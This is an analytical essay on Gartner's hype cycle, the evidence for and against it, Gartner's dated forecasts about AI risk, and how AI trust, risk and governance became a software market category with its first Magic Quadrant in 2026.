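| Rankings of vendors | Statements and their world | Strong but contested | Analysts defend the result and the process behind it |
| Long-range predictions | Visions let loose | Some, typically temporary | Little scrutiny, and no visible penalty for error |

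The ratings are judgements from fieldwork, and Pollock and Williams present them as a first attempt. They also measure something different from MacKenzie's types, because "strong" influence could push a market towards what analysts describe or away from it. Still, if the ratings carry over to AI, the existence of the category "AI governance platforms" should affect companies' budgets more than Gartner's prediction that the market will pass $1 billion by 2030.

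### How analysts turn excitement into a plan

Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, return to Gartner with far more material. Their *Appendix Research Design and Methods* lists more than 140 interviews, eight internal documents on how to make a hype cycle, and roughly 800 hours of observation at events for analyst relations staff, who deal with analysts on behalf of vendors. Pollock also won a seat on the board of the analyst relations profession's institute. This gave him access that few academics get, but he was not entirely an outsider, since he helped to run the industry's annual awards.

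In the book's sixth chapter, on the making of the hype cycle, Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner's analysts used balancing, reconciling and timing to turn hype into something a company can plan around. Managers had previously treated hype as noise.

*Balancing* means putting a warning and an encouragement on the same chart. Analysts use the hump to warn clients about vendors' promises and the slope to encourage clients to buy. Gartner labels its bold, moderate and cautious clients Types A, B and C. One analyst described recommending online finance software that was past its peak to Type A companies while telling Types B and C that it wasn't for them yet. A technology's position on the chart can therefore lead some companies to spend and others to hold back.

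In *reconciling*, Gartner's analysts argue over where each dot belongs, which is meant to keep them from getting carried away themselves. One admitted that it is human nature to think the things you study are more advanced than they are, and so to move their dots along too fast. Each dot may have its own owner, and the analysts in charge of a chart have to get dozens of owners to agree, which one of them compared to herding cats. Analysts spoke of haggling and even fighting. Colleagues demand evidence, although for a young technology there may not be much.

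*Timing* is the decision about when to move a dot, and moving it too early or too late can cause problems. Analysts now tell recruits to remember the smartphone, whose importance they had underestimated. A client, on the other hand, once complained that it had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance quickly, and then couldn't deploy it. An analyst who has moved a dot too far is supposed to leave it there until the market catches up. "We never go backwards," one said, because that would mean admitting an error. But Gartner does sometimes move dots back. Its 2024 hype cycle for AI put edge AI and cloud AI services at earlier points than the year before, and its analysts presented such moves as refinements.

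Pollock and Williams are much less sure what buyers do with the chart. One analyst recalled big American banks that spent their innovation budgets on the basis of hype cycles, and another said vendors sometimes change their plans to suit the chart. Both accounts come from people who make the charts for a living. Pollock and Williams concede that they haven't yet studied in depth how the companies that adopt technology act on the charts, and their appendix gives interview counts for analysts, vendors' staff and start-ups but not for buyers. The book is therefore only weak evidence about whether analysts' expectations affect spending, though it is strong evidence about how analysts produce them.

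It also leaves open whether the hype cycle would make itself more or less accurate. If clients took Gartner's most cautious advice, holding back at the peak and buying in the trough if the technology suited them, the peak would be lower and the trough shallower. The curve would then describe the market less well, which would make it counterperformative. But if clients buy whatever is near the peak because everyone is talking about it, and cancel projects when the technology starts to slide towards the trough, they make the curve more accurate. Pollock and Williams mention the related danger that calling a technology "overhyped" can scare off investment and end a project that might have succeeded. They say that such effects need more study.

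### Is the hype cycle a folk theory?

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called the hype cycle a "folk theory" in 2006. He meant an expectation that is based on some experience but has not necessarily been checked, and is robust mainly because people accept it. He thought the hype cycle was a perfect example because people recognised it everywhere and drew conclusions from it, yet it was "not an object of systematic research". He later called it "plainly wrong" as a description, though he granted that it made a plausible story.

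A folk theory such as the hype cycle can do harm even when everyone finds it helpful. Pierre-Benoît Joly, a French social scientist whom Pollock and Williams discuss, pointed out that the hype cycle makes disappointment look natural. If a trough always comes before success, a broken promise looks like a normal stage, and nobody has to answer for it. A company whose AI testing programme had stalled could use the same excuse.

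Pollock and Williams replied in 2010 that Rip paid too much attention to how widely people accept the chart and too little to how analysts produce it. In their view, calling such a tool a folk theory suggests that it could be more or less arbitrary and would work just as well if enough people copied it. They thought this gave too little credit to the research, review and argument that go into analysts' products. In *After Hype* they add that academic critics may be right about the curve and still miss its practical importance. Many managers know that technologies don't always follow the curve but use it anyway. Pollock had earlier found that Gartner's clients were similarly wary of its rankings but treated them as consequential.

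The reply is right about influence but doesn't validate the curve. When sixty analysts argue over a dot, they are deciding where on the curve a technology belongs, and however carefully they do this, it can't establish whether technologies follow the curve at all. The rule against moving dots backwards is also hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence keeps the tool in check. But Rip's objection doesn't imply that the hype cycle has no influence. A manager may doubt the chart and still follow it, because the board has seen it and a decision that agrees with Gartner is easier to defend.

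### A model of one company's budget

An invented example makes the types easier to compare. A firm needs to spend 100 on safety, in the sense that it would choose this sum if it knew nothing about anyone else's plans. An analyst forecasts that its peers will spend 200. The firm then sets its budget by this rule:

budget = 100 + *w* × (200 − 100)

The weight *w* measures how much the forecast changes what the firm does, whether or not the firm believes it. A sceptical firm that wants to look normal can therefore have a high *w*.

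| *w* | Budget | Type | What the managers might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Barnesian | If everyone spends 200, spending less will look negligent |
| 0.5 | 150 | Effective | Others may know something, so it is worth going halfway |
| 0 | 100 | Generic | It is an interesting number for the slides |
| −0.25 | 75 | Counterperformative | The others will pay to develop the tools, and they will be cheaper next year |

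One firm can't make a forecast about its peers come true, so the third column assumes that the peers also start from 100 and follow the same rule. With *w* = 1 they all spend 200 and the forecast is right. With *w* = 0.5 they spend 150, so the forecast is still 50 too high. One could call this partly Barnesian, since spending has moved towards the forecast. With *w* = −0.25 they spend 75, so the forecast is 125 too high, compared with 100 if nobody had read it.

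If *w* = 1, firms spend whatever the analyst forecasts, so a forecast of 300 or 50 would also have come true. A perfect record would then show that firms follow the forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the analyst understands the firms. For any other value of *w*, the only forecast that comes true is 100, which is what the firms would have spent anyway. This is because a forecast *F* comes true when it equals the budget it produces, so *F* = 100 + *w*(*F* − 100). That rearranges to (1 − *w*)(*F* − 100) = 0, which means either *w* is 1 or *F* is 100.

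Real companies have a harder task than this hypothetical one, because Gartner forecasts totals for whole markets, and a bank can't learn from those what other banks will spend. Executives in the IBM survey expected AI ethics to account for 8.6% of their AI spending, which is closer to a figure that a finance director could copy.

Now suppose an outsider knows the forecast of 200 and sees that a firm has spent 150. It is tempting to conclude that the forecast raised the budget by half. But the outsider can't see what the firm needed, and at least three histories fit:

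- The firm needed 100 and went halfway to the forecast (*w* = 0.5).
- It needed 150 and ignored the forecast (*w* = 0).
- It needed 160 and cut back because others seemed to be doing plenty (*w* = −0.25).

The observed budget gives one equation with two unknowns, the need and *w*. Even a budget of 200 wouldn't prove that *w* is 1, because the firm might have needed 200.

Following the firm over time doesn't help to estimate *w* if a new law changes both the firm's need and the analysts' forecast. Suppose the law raises the need from 100 to 150 and the forecast from 200 to 250. A firm that never reads forecasts would increase its budget from 100 to 150. An observer would see the forecast and the budget both rise by 50 and would calculate a *w* of 1, although the firm's true *w* is 0.

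To measure *w*, a researcher needs firms with the same need that have seen different forecasts. If one firm sees a forecast of 200 and spends 150, and another sees 300 and spends 200, then the extra 100 in the forecast has added 50 to the budget and *w* is 0.5. Analysts don't assign forecasts to firms at random, so the researcher would have to find an accident that had nearly the same effect as random assignment, such as a group of companies losing their Gartner subscriptions in a merger for reasons unrelated to AI.

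## Do hype cycles and analysts' forecasts hold up?

Hype cycles and analysts' forecasts hold up only in part. A forecast can change a company's budget whether or not it is accurate, so its accuracy has to be tested separately. Researchers have fairly good evidence that excitement about a new technology often overshoots and then drops, but much weaker evidence for the recovery in the second half of Gartner's curve. Gartner also publishes forecasts about AI risk that give numbers and deadlines but leave out definitions needed to score them.

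### Following the dots across the charts

One way to test the hype cycle is to track technologies across Gartner's charts over time. If they follow the curve, a technology's dot should start on the left and move a little further right every year or two until it reaches the plateau.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found "incongruences" in Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype but look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of a technology's life, with or without Gartner's curve.

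Six years earlier, in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. They then checked three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it) against outside data, counting news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and asked for a mathematical model that would let Gartner quantify its analysis.

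The charts cover only seven years, though. In 2003 Gartner estimated that a normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the curve and that a slow one may take one or two decades. Many of the 46 technologies therefore had no time to finish, so it would be unfair to count them as failures. The objection to Gartner's method holds regardless of how those technologies turn out.

Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed a longer run of hype cycle charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after searching Google for an earlier review and finding nothing useful. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that nobody remarks on it, and "emergent computing", which vanished. It also showed speech recognition as almost ready, decades too early.

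Mullany went through all seventeen of Gartner's charts for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", according to a passage quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. He thinks people believe in the curve because they remember that the technologies they use today were once overhyped, and forget the ones that never came back. His firm, Icon Ventures, summed up how Gartner's predictions had held up as "Not that well". This was one investor's reading of the charts, and deciding whether a technology followed the curve takes some judgement.

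The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough don't rise again.

If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of all technologies enter the trough, because the four-tenths of them that recover make up a fifth of the total. Out of 100 technologies, 50 would enter the trough, of which 20 would recover and 30 wouldn't. The Economist doesn't give this breakdown, which depends on an estimate it qualifies with "maybe". A manager who assumes that a technology in the trough will recover would then be wrong more often than right.

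Six in ten dots didn't complete the curve, but that share could be too high, because some technologies that had not recovered by 2024 may still do so. Gartner's own practice could bias it downwards. Pollock and Williams found that its analysts are reluctant to move a dot backwards, which should make the dots follow the curve more closely than the technologies themselves do.

### Measuring expectations from outside

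A weakness of tests based on Gartner's charts is that when a technology doesn't follow the curve, the curve may be wrong or an analyst may have plotted the technology in the wrong place. Other researchers have therefore tried to measure expectations independently of Gartner. Shi and Herniman (2023) observe in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that these researchers usually count something that should rise and fall with expectations, such as press coverage, patents or searches.

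van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older ones. They concluded that hype patterns "indeed vary a lot". Shi and Herniman add that the measure was the number of articles in the New York Times. Coverage of gene therapy took twenty years to peak, and a second peak later exceeded the first by more than 20%. Gartner's curve has no second, higher peak. But an article count can't tell hope from alarm, since a patient's death in a trial makes headlines too.

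Some results are more favorable to Gartner's hype cycle. In 2012 S. P. Jun tested the curve on hybrid cars and reported that consumers' searches supported one of its two components and carmakers' patent applications supported the other. Alkemade and Suurs, as described by Shi and Herniman, collected several thousand public statements about three new fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Positive statements far outnumbered negative ones, and they rose and fell much like the hump on Gartner's chart. Campani and Vaglio (2014) wrote in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* that earlier researchers had been "scarcely successful" in verifying the cycle. Their own model, which they tested on publications about OLEDs (the light-emitting materials in many phone screens), matched the data "at least at a qualitative level".

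Shi and Herniman mostly offer a theory of why hype has this shape. Emotional appeals, such as "this will change everything", spread and fade quickly. Logical arguments, such as "this cuts our energy bill by a tenth", spread more slowly because people need knowledge and time to follow them. Together, the two produce a hump followed by a slow rise. In what Shi and Herniman call a preliminary test, they interviewed experts on impact investing, which aims to solve social problems as well as earn a return. In the experts' accounts of 2005 to 2018, emotional expectations peaked around 2009 and then subsided, while logical ones rose steadily. The theory is plausible, but asking people to remember a boom risks the bias that Mullany warned about.

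The test most closely related to AI also covers the shortest period. In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) scored the tone of tweets about ChatGPT and similar tools from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive) during the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release. The average rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong concluded that public opinion had followed the hype cycle.

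The fall was real but small, at 0.13 on a scale with a range of 2, and the recovery made up less than a quarter of it. The pattern could also appear by chance. If each day's score were random and unrelated to the day before, about 48% of 100-day series would have their highest score before their lowest, with at least a day before the high and a day after the low. The line would then rise to a peak, fall to a trough and partly recover, as the hype cycle requires. Truong's line is smoother than random noise, so 48% isn't the probability that the result is a fluke. But passing a test that nearly half of all random series would pass is only weak evidence for the curve. A stronger test would set in advance how high the peak must be and how long each stage should last.

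| Test | What it followed | Measure of expectations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinert and Leifer | 46 energy and utility technologies, three in depth | Gartner's charts, news counts, searches | Strong criticism of Gartner's method |
| Dedehayir and Steinert | Gartner's technology databases | Gartner's own reports | Inconsistencies in the reports |
| Mullany | Emerging technologies, 2000–2016 | Gartner's charts | The median technology doesn't follow the curve |
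| The Economist | Breakthrough technologies over decades | Gartner's charts and other data | Perhaps a fifth complete it |
| van Lente and colleagues | Internet telephony, gene therapy, superconductors | Newspaper articles | Shapes vary widely |
| Jun | Hybrid cars | Searches and patents | Each fits one component |
| Campani and Vaglio | OLEDs | Research publications | Rough fit |
| Shi and Herniman | Impact investing | Experts' recollections | Emotional hump, steady logical rise |
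| Truong | Generative AI | Tone of tweets | Peak, dip and partial recovery in 100 days |

Researchers who started from a single well-known technology mostly found something like the curve. Those who followed a whole population of technologies mostly didn't.

### Survivors, new names and a curve that stretches

This pattern is partly due to survivorship bias. Researchers are drawn to hybrid cars and OLEDs because they succeeded, and are unlikely to spend a year studying the search traffic of a gadget that failed. The published cases therefore include a higher share of recoveries than occurs among technologies overall.

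Gartner's way of choosing technologies adds another bias. *The hype cycle* (Bicheno, 2010) reports that Jackie Fenn, who invented the hype cycle, said the emerging-technologies chart features some technologies because of their "particularly high levels of hype" and others because Gartner expects them to matter. Technologies chosen for unusually high hype are likely to have less of it later, just as most days that follow the ten wettest days of the year are drier. Some of the slide from peak to trough may therefore come from selection rather than disillusionment.

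Changes in terminology can also make hype cycles hard to trace. In 2003 Gartner described how grid computing had split into commercial and scientific grids, and how machine learning had merged with statistical methods in the 1990s to become "data mining". A researcher counting articles by term would have seen machine learning fade and data mining take off as a new technology, even though much of the work was the same.

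The measures can also conflict. Truong found that the number of tweets about generative AI began to recover after day 30, just as their tone was getting worse, so the second month was a recovery by volume but the trough by tone. Howard Fosdick, whom Gartner credits with noting that hype comes before maturity, had proposed a broader measure. According to RexxInfo's *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, it includes trade-press articles, conferences, vendors' advertisements and the number of industry analysts who discuss the technology. By that measure, analysts who discuss a technology add to the hype they are supposed to be observing.

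The hype cycle's time axis also has no units. Gene therapy took twenty years to reach its first peak in the New York Times, while generative AI took about a month on Twitter. If both count as examples of the same curve, it is hard to say what speed would be evidence against it.

Gartner has never claimed that every technology moves smoothly from left to right. Its 2003 guide named several kinds of exception:

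| Gartner's term | What happens | Example in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Companies adopt it within two to four years, and it skips the peak and the trough | Instant messaging |
| Phoenix | It keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment | Artificial intelligence |
| Ghost | It basically works, but too few people want it, so it lingers in the trough | Video on demand |
| Extinct | A competing technology replaces it before it reaches the plateau | Analog high-definition television |
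| Embedded | It disappears into other products and is no longer a category | Push technology |

Gartner's list of exceptions is sensible, although video on demand did go on to succeed. But the list allows for technologies that skip the trough, stay in it, die in it or repeat the cycle, so almost any history fits. The same guide's claim that "most technologies conform" can still be tested, and Mullany and The Economist tested and rejected it.

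Gartner now describes the hype cycle as "an objective map" of an innovation's risks and opportunities. Its 2003 account was more modest and probably more accurate. In that account, analysts relied mainly on the level of hype to place young technologies on the cycle, and on performance and adoption to place older ones. A technology could also be at two stages at once. Speech recognition was on the "slope of enlightenment" in call centres while it was in the "trough of disillusionment" on desktop computers.

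### Fenn's defence

Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Fenn describing the curve as "really an observation" about how people react to new technology. She says the backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple".

She also wrote a book with her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino that points to real booms and busts. According to a review, Supply Chain Movement's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, they use Amazon's share price and investment in China to argue that the pattern is more than a theory, and also cite the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip craze. This is a better kind of evidence than a chart drawn by analysts, because share prices have units, the dates are exact, and investors lose money when they are wrong.

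The evidence supports the first half of the curve well. The Economist, though sceptical, agrees that railways and the internet went through euphoria, a crash and then wide use. In both cases the boom helped bring about the recovery by paying for the track and fibre-optic cable that people used afterwards.

The examples are misleading about the second half, the recovery. Amazon recovered, but the crash of 2000 also led to the failure of 135 big internet companies, from garden.com to pets.com, whose shareholders never saw a slope of enlightenment. Tulip prices collapsed, and no plateau of productivity followed. The Economist also lists cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without a bust, while home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes went from excitement to disappointment and have so far made no real comeback.

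Gartner explained the hype cycle in 2003 by saying that the constant in the equation "is people, not the technology". People do get carried away, so this is a good reason to expect enthusiasm to rise and then fall, but not to expect it to recover. Recovery depends on whether someone can make the technology work at a price that others will pay.

### AI in the trough

In January 2026, John-David Lovelock, an analyst at Gartner, said AI would be in the trough of disillusionment "throughout 2026". In the same announcement, Gartner forecast that spending on AI would rise by 44% that year.

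Gartner forecast growth of about 42% in infrastructure and about 47% in everything else, with AI software up 60% and AI services up 34%. These figures don't support the idea that cloud companies are buying chips while everyone else loses interest.

Lovelock's explanation is that companies in this stage mostly get AI from their existing software suppliers and start fewer ambitious projects of their own. For example, a bank's managers might be disappointed with AI and give up on building a chatbot, but the bank could still spend more on AI because its office software now includes an AI assistant and costs more.

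It isn't clear how much of AI the label covers. That same month, Gartner's *IT Spending Forecast 4Q25* (2026) described only generative AI as entering the trough, because early projects had faltered. Spreadsheet forecasts, fraud detection and warehouse robots are also AI, and there is no reason their reputations should all fall in the same year.

Meanwhile, AI's abilities were improving fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours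 on newer, harder tasks.

METR's finding doesn't prove Gartner wrong. A model can get much better at programming while a hospital still can't get it to work with its patient records, and the hospital's managers may be right to feel let down. The trough label seems to reflect whether executives think their own AI projects have been worthwhile. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* used it in much the same way. When Lovelock said that many bosses were sliding into the trough, about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as that February.

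Whether AI spent 2026 in the trough depends on which of Gartner's definitions you use. The older one would suggest it did not. In 2003 Gartner wrote that a technology starting to climb out of the trough often has well under 5% of its potential market, but Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17% of organisations had already deployed AI agents, which are only one kind of AI. The current definition puts more weight on low returns and performance problems among early adopters, and AI fits that fairly well.

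### Timing safety work by the curve

The hype cycle's trough is a poor reason for a manager to hold back on AI safety, because the harm AI can do inside a company depends on how much the company uses it, what the company allows it to do and how often it makes mistakes.

A hypothetical bank's AI agent handles 1,000 refunds a week in January and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 errors. By December it gets only 1% wrong but handles 4,000 refunds a week, so it makes 40 errors. The need for someone to check refunds has doubled, even if the board spent the year complaining that AI was a letdown.

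Sometimes the trough does reduce the risk. If the bank cancels the agent, it no longer has to check the agent's refunds. But then the manager should cut the work because the agent is gone, which the bank's own list of AI systems will show more reliably than Gartner's chart.

A more reasonable argument for waiting concerns the products. In its October announcement, Gartner says that the market for AI observability (software that monitors AI systems for silent failures and plausible but wrong answers) is immature, and that many suppliers cover only one layer of the technology. A company that signs a five-year contract now might regret it, so waiting for better software is sensible, but that doesn't justify leaving the agent unchecked in the meantime. The company could rent a tool for a year, have employees check a sample of the agent's decisions, or cap the refunds that the agent can approve.

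Gartner doesn't advise holding back either. In the same announcement, it calls governance a "prerequisite" for expanding AI agent use and tells leaders not to leave it until later. Gartner sells advice on governance, so it gains if leaders agree. In its 2003 guide, Gartner also warned that the hype cycle wasn't the best tool for ranking a company's own priorities, and recommended methods that compare the options directly, such as scorecards. For safety work, a scorecard might list each AI system, the worst thing it could plausibly do and when someone last tested it.

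### Gartner's dated forecasts about AI risk

A technology's position on a hype cycle is hard to prove wrong, but a forecast with a number and a deadline should be easier to test. Gartner has made several such forecasts about AI risk. Three bear directly on safety spending, and nobody seems to have published an assessment of their accuracy.

The forecast most attractive to a finance director promised better results. Gartner predicted that by 2026, organisations that "operationalise" AI transparency, trust and security (make them part of daily practice) would see a 50% improvement in their AI models' adoption, business goals and user acceptance. Although 2026 has arrived, the forecast can't be scored as it stands, because it is unclear whether the improvement is over the company's own past or over other companies. A 50% improvement can also be impossible for companies that were already doing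 well. If users already accept 80% of a model's recommendations, it would take acceptance to 120%.

Even if a researcher settled those questions and found that companies with good AI governance had more successful models, the governance might not be the cause, because well-run companies may be better at both. The IBM and McKinsey surveys, which link spending on ethics or responsible AI to higher profits, have the same problem and don't measure what Gartner predicted. A fair test would compare similar companies that adopted these practices at different times, using the same measures of success before and after adoption.

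Gartner's grimmest forecast is closer to being testable. It predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because of insufficient guardrails. The forecast has a specific number and date, and it concerns an event outside Gartner's control. The deadline is only weeks away.

Deciding what to count is difficult. A claim might be a lawsuit, a demand to an insurer or a lawyer's letter that leads to a private settlement. The AI might be a chatbot, a driver-assistance system or software that helps doctors read scans. If 300 families join a single lawsuit, that could count as one claim or 300. Courts don't keep a separate list of deaths involving AI, so someone would have to go through the cases and judge whether better guardrails would have prevented each death.

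A scorer could test Gartner's forecast more simply by counting only lawsuits in public court records that blame an AI system for a death. A count above 2,000 would confirm the number, though not Gartner's explanation for it. A lower count would refute the forecast only if Gartner had agreed to this method beforehand, because the count would miss settlements and claims in countries whose records are hard to search.

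In October 2026 Gartner repeated its forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects that use AI agents by the end of 2027, because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. It is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

Gartner reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to do so within two years. If they follow through, many projects will begin shortly before the deadline and have little time to fail. For example, companies might start 100 projects by the end of 2025 and cancel 45 of them, then start another 200 in 2026 and 2027 and cancel 30 of those by the deadline. The cancellation rate would be 45% for the early projects but only 25% for all 300, so Gartner's forecast would be correct only if the later projects were excluded.

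Companies also tend to end failed projects quietly. They may call them "paused" or fold them into a larger programme with a new name. A survey could ask about this, but an executive who championed a project might not describe it as cancelled. Some companies may even cancel projects because they read the forecast, which would help make it come true.

Gartner's 40% forecast is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If companies normally abandon 40% of their ambitious software projects, we learn little about AI from the forecast. Even if everyone agreed that 45% of the projects had been abandoned, we would learn little about safety, because Gartner lists three causes joined by "or", and every one of those projects could have ended because it cost too much. To find out whether weak risk controls were to blame, researchers would have to ask the companies why they stopped each project, and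 preferably see the test results the companies had at the time.

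## How did AI risk become a product category?

Gartner made AI risk a product category by naming it, grouping vendors under the name, choosing criteria to compare them and charting the results. This took about five years, during which the category's name and scope changed. If Pollock and Williams are right that market categories influence buyers more than predictions do, creating this category may have affected safety budgets more than any of Gartner's forecasts.

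### How analysts build a category, and why they drop it

In the seventh chapter of *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams call this process "category-work". They interviewed analysts at Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and divide the work into four steps:

1. Framing. An analyst names a market and draws a boundary around it, which lets the firm estimate its size and growth. One analyst said this "puts a stake in the sand".
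2. Allocating. Analysts decide which vendors belong. Vendors are eager to help, and after a report on a fast-growing new sector, one analyst said, "the phone doesn't stop".
3. Discriminating. Analysts choose criteria that separate the vendors. One aimed for about five main criteria and perhaps 25 in all, counting the sub-criteria.
4. Figuring. Analysts turn the comparison into a picture, such as a Magic Quadrant.

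Analysts can easily leave out safety when they choose criteria. The analyst with 25 criteria wanted ones that she could measure and that would separate the vendors, because a chart with everyone "lumped in the middle" helps nobody choose. Suppose no vendor in a market can tell a customer whether a model would help someone build a weapon. They would all score zero on that criterion, so it wouldn't help rank them, and an analyst would have a reason to leave it out however much it mattered.

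The chart also needs a suitable number of vendors. A Gartner analyst put the ideal at 15 to 25, while Forrester looked for 10 to 12 and IDC for 10 to 15. Nobody could read a chart with 200 vendors, and with only five, clients have little reason to call an analyst for advice. Splitting a crowded category, as Gartner did with social software, doesn't always work. When one Forrester analyst was trying to separate software for small companies from software for large ones, some vendors wanted to take part in only one of the new categories.

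Many categories don't last. Around 2002 Gartner had a single category for suites of customer relationship management software, but dropped it because about 90% of clients' questions concerned just one part of the suite, such as marketing campaigns. Gartner replaced it with 16 charts and tracked another 48 small markets internally. It gave a small market its own chart when there were enough vendors and client interest, and merged or dropped others. Another analyst recalled a firm that launched "SOA 2.0", an update to a popular approach to software design, and abandoned it after a backlash from clients.

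Analysts also have a commercial reason to keep inventing names, because they need to seem ahead of the market. One analyst said that once they have named everything, they have to rename it. The turnover may be speeding up. At a forum hosted by the University of Edinburgh Business School (2024), Rory Duncan, drawing on his experience at IDC, said there had been a "real push" for new categories since the start of the pandemic, though this was his impression rather than a count. Pollock and Williams had earlier called the influence of categories enduring. That is hard to reconcile with so much turnover, but they argue that even a short-lived category directs buyers' attention while it exists.

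### The naming of AI TRiSM

Gartner's first lasting name for the market was AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management), which probably dates from 2021 or 2022. In January 2021 Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst who started the coverage, was still writing about managing AI risk within Gartner's "MOST framework", according to a post G5 Cybersecurity copied from her blog. By September 2022 AI TRiSM was on Gartner's hype cycle for AI. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Wiles, 2022) grouped it with responsible AI, digital ethics and AI teaching kits.

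The name is a little older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Gartner's profile page *Avivah Litan* describes the coverage as "in strong demand since the launch of ChatGPT". This fits Pollock and Williams's argument that clients' questions decide which categories survive, because analysts coined the term before most companies were worried and the worry then gave analysts a reason to keep it. ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* reported that Gartner also promoted AI TRiSM to security chiefs with the forecast of 50% better results by 2026.

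Gartner's early definition of AI TRiSM, in *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024*, was broad. It covered fairness, reliability, robustness and data protection, with tools for explaining models, monitoring them and resisting attacks. Much of the advice didn't require buying anything. Gartner told companies to set up a unit for the work, keep testing the safety of all the AI they used, and require vendors to provide verifiable evidence of how their AI behaves. It also complained that most organisations thought about these matters only once a system was in use, when controls are harder to add.

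In that report, Gartner placed AI TRiSM at the Peak of Inflated Expectations but estimated that 5% to 20% of the target audience had already adopted it. That is a high share for that stage by the standard of Gartner's 2003 guide. A year later, Gartner (2025) said AI TRiSM and multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text) were "dominating" the peak.

By then Gartner had divided AI TRiSM into four layers, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes:

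- AI governance sets policies and decides who is accountable for AI systems.
- Runtime inspection and enforcement watches models and agents as they work, looking for anomalies, policy violations and security threats.
- Information governance limits which data the AI can reach.
- Infrastructure and stack applies ordinary controls, such as network and cloud security, to the computers that run AI.

The top two layers are new to AI and are partly merging into their own market, according to *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a page where the governance software vendor Monitaur offers readers Gartner's guide. The bottom two are mostly older products with a new use. A bank could therefore report that it had invested in AI TRiSM after extending its existing network security to a few more servers. The extension might be worth the money, but it wouldn't show whether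 the bank's loan model treats applicants fairly.

### A separate market for governance platforms

AI governance platforms first appeared on the AI hype cycle in 2025, according to Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). Credo AI's *AI Governance Has Become a Board-Level Priority* cites a Gartner Market Guide for these platforms, published on 4 November that year. Litan was one of the guide's six authors.

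Gartner's guide distinguishes AI governance platforms from general software for governance, risk and compliance (GRC) and from data science tools, according to Monitaur's *2025 Gartner® Market Guide to AI Governance Platforms*. In February 2026 Lauren Kornutick, the guide's lead author, said that traditional GRC tools were "simply not equipped" for the risks of AI. Gartner also expects large enterprises to use an average of ten GRC products by 2028, up from eight in 2025. Gartner was therefore telling clients to expect to buy these platforms in addition to the tools they already had.

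Kornutick's main evidence was a 2025 Gartner survey of 360 organisations. Those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at AI governance as those without one. But organisations that already take governance seriously may be more likely to buy the software. Gartner also didn't explain in the announcement how it measured effectiveness. If respondents rated themselves, those who had just bought a platform might have rated themselves too highly. The share of highly effective organisations is also unclear, since a ratio of 3.4 could mean 68% with a platform and 20% without, or 17% and 5%.

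Vendors entered the category from several existing software markets. Gartner Peer Insights, a site where customers review software, lists 54 products in *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*. They include Microsoft's software for managing data, a privacy tool called MineOS, a general GRC product from LogicGate and a data science platform from Domino Data Lab. The last two come from markets that Gartner tries to separate from this one in its guide. The first 20 products listed had only 53 ratings between them, including 11 for Microsoft's.

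The new boundary also changed which companies counted as suppliers. Gartner's 2024 profile of AI TRiSM named eight sample vendors, including Lasso Security, Prompt Security and TrojAI. Only one of the eight, ModelOp, was among the 13 vendors that Gartner ranked in AI governance two years later. That ranking covered software for managing policies and records, while the earlier list included more security specialists, so the absence of the other seven doesn't necessarily mean Gartner had changed its mind about them.

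### The first Magic Quadrant

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026, seven months after the Market Guide. It included 13 vendors, slightly fewer than the 15 to 25 that one Gartner analyst considered ideal. The Leaders were IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo. According to OneTrust, another vendor on the chart, IBM was placed highest and furthest to the right. Holistic AI was the only Challenger, and the other nine vendors, including OneTrust, were Visionaries or Niche Players.

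A companion report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), scores the products themselves on 13 capabilities for four uses: risk and compliance, security, governance operations, and the governance of AI agents.

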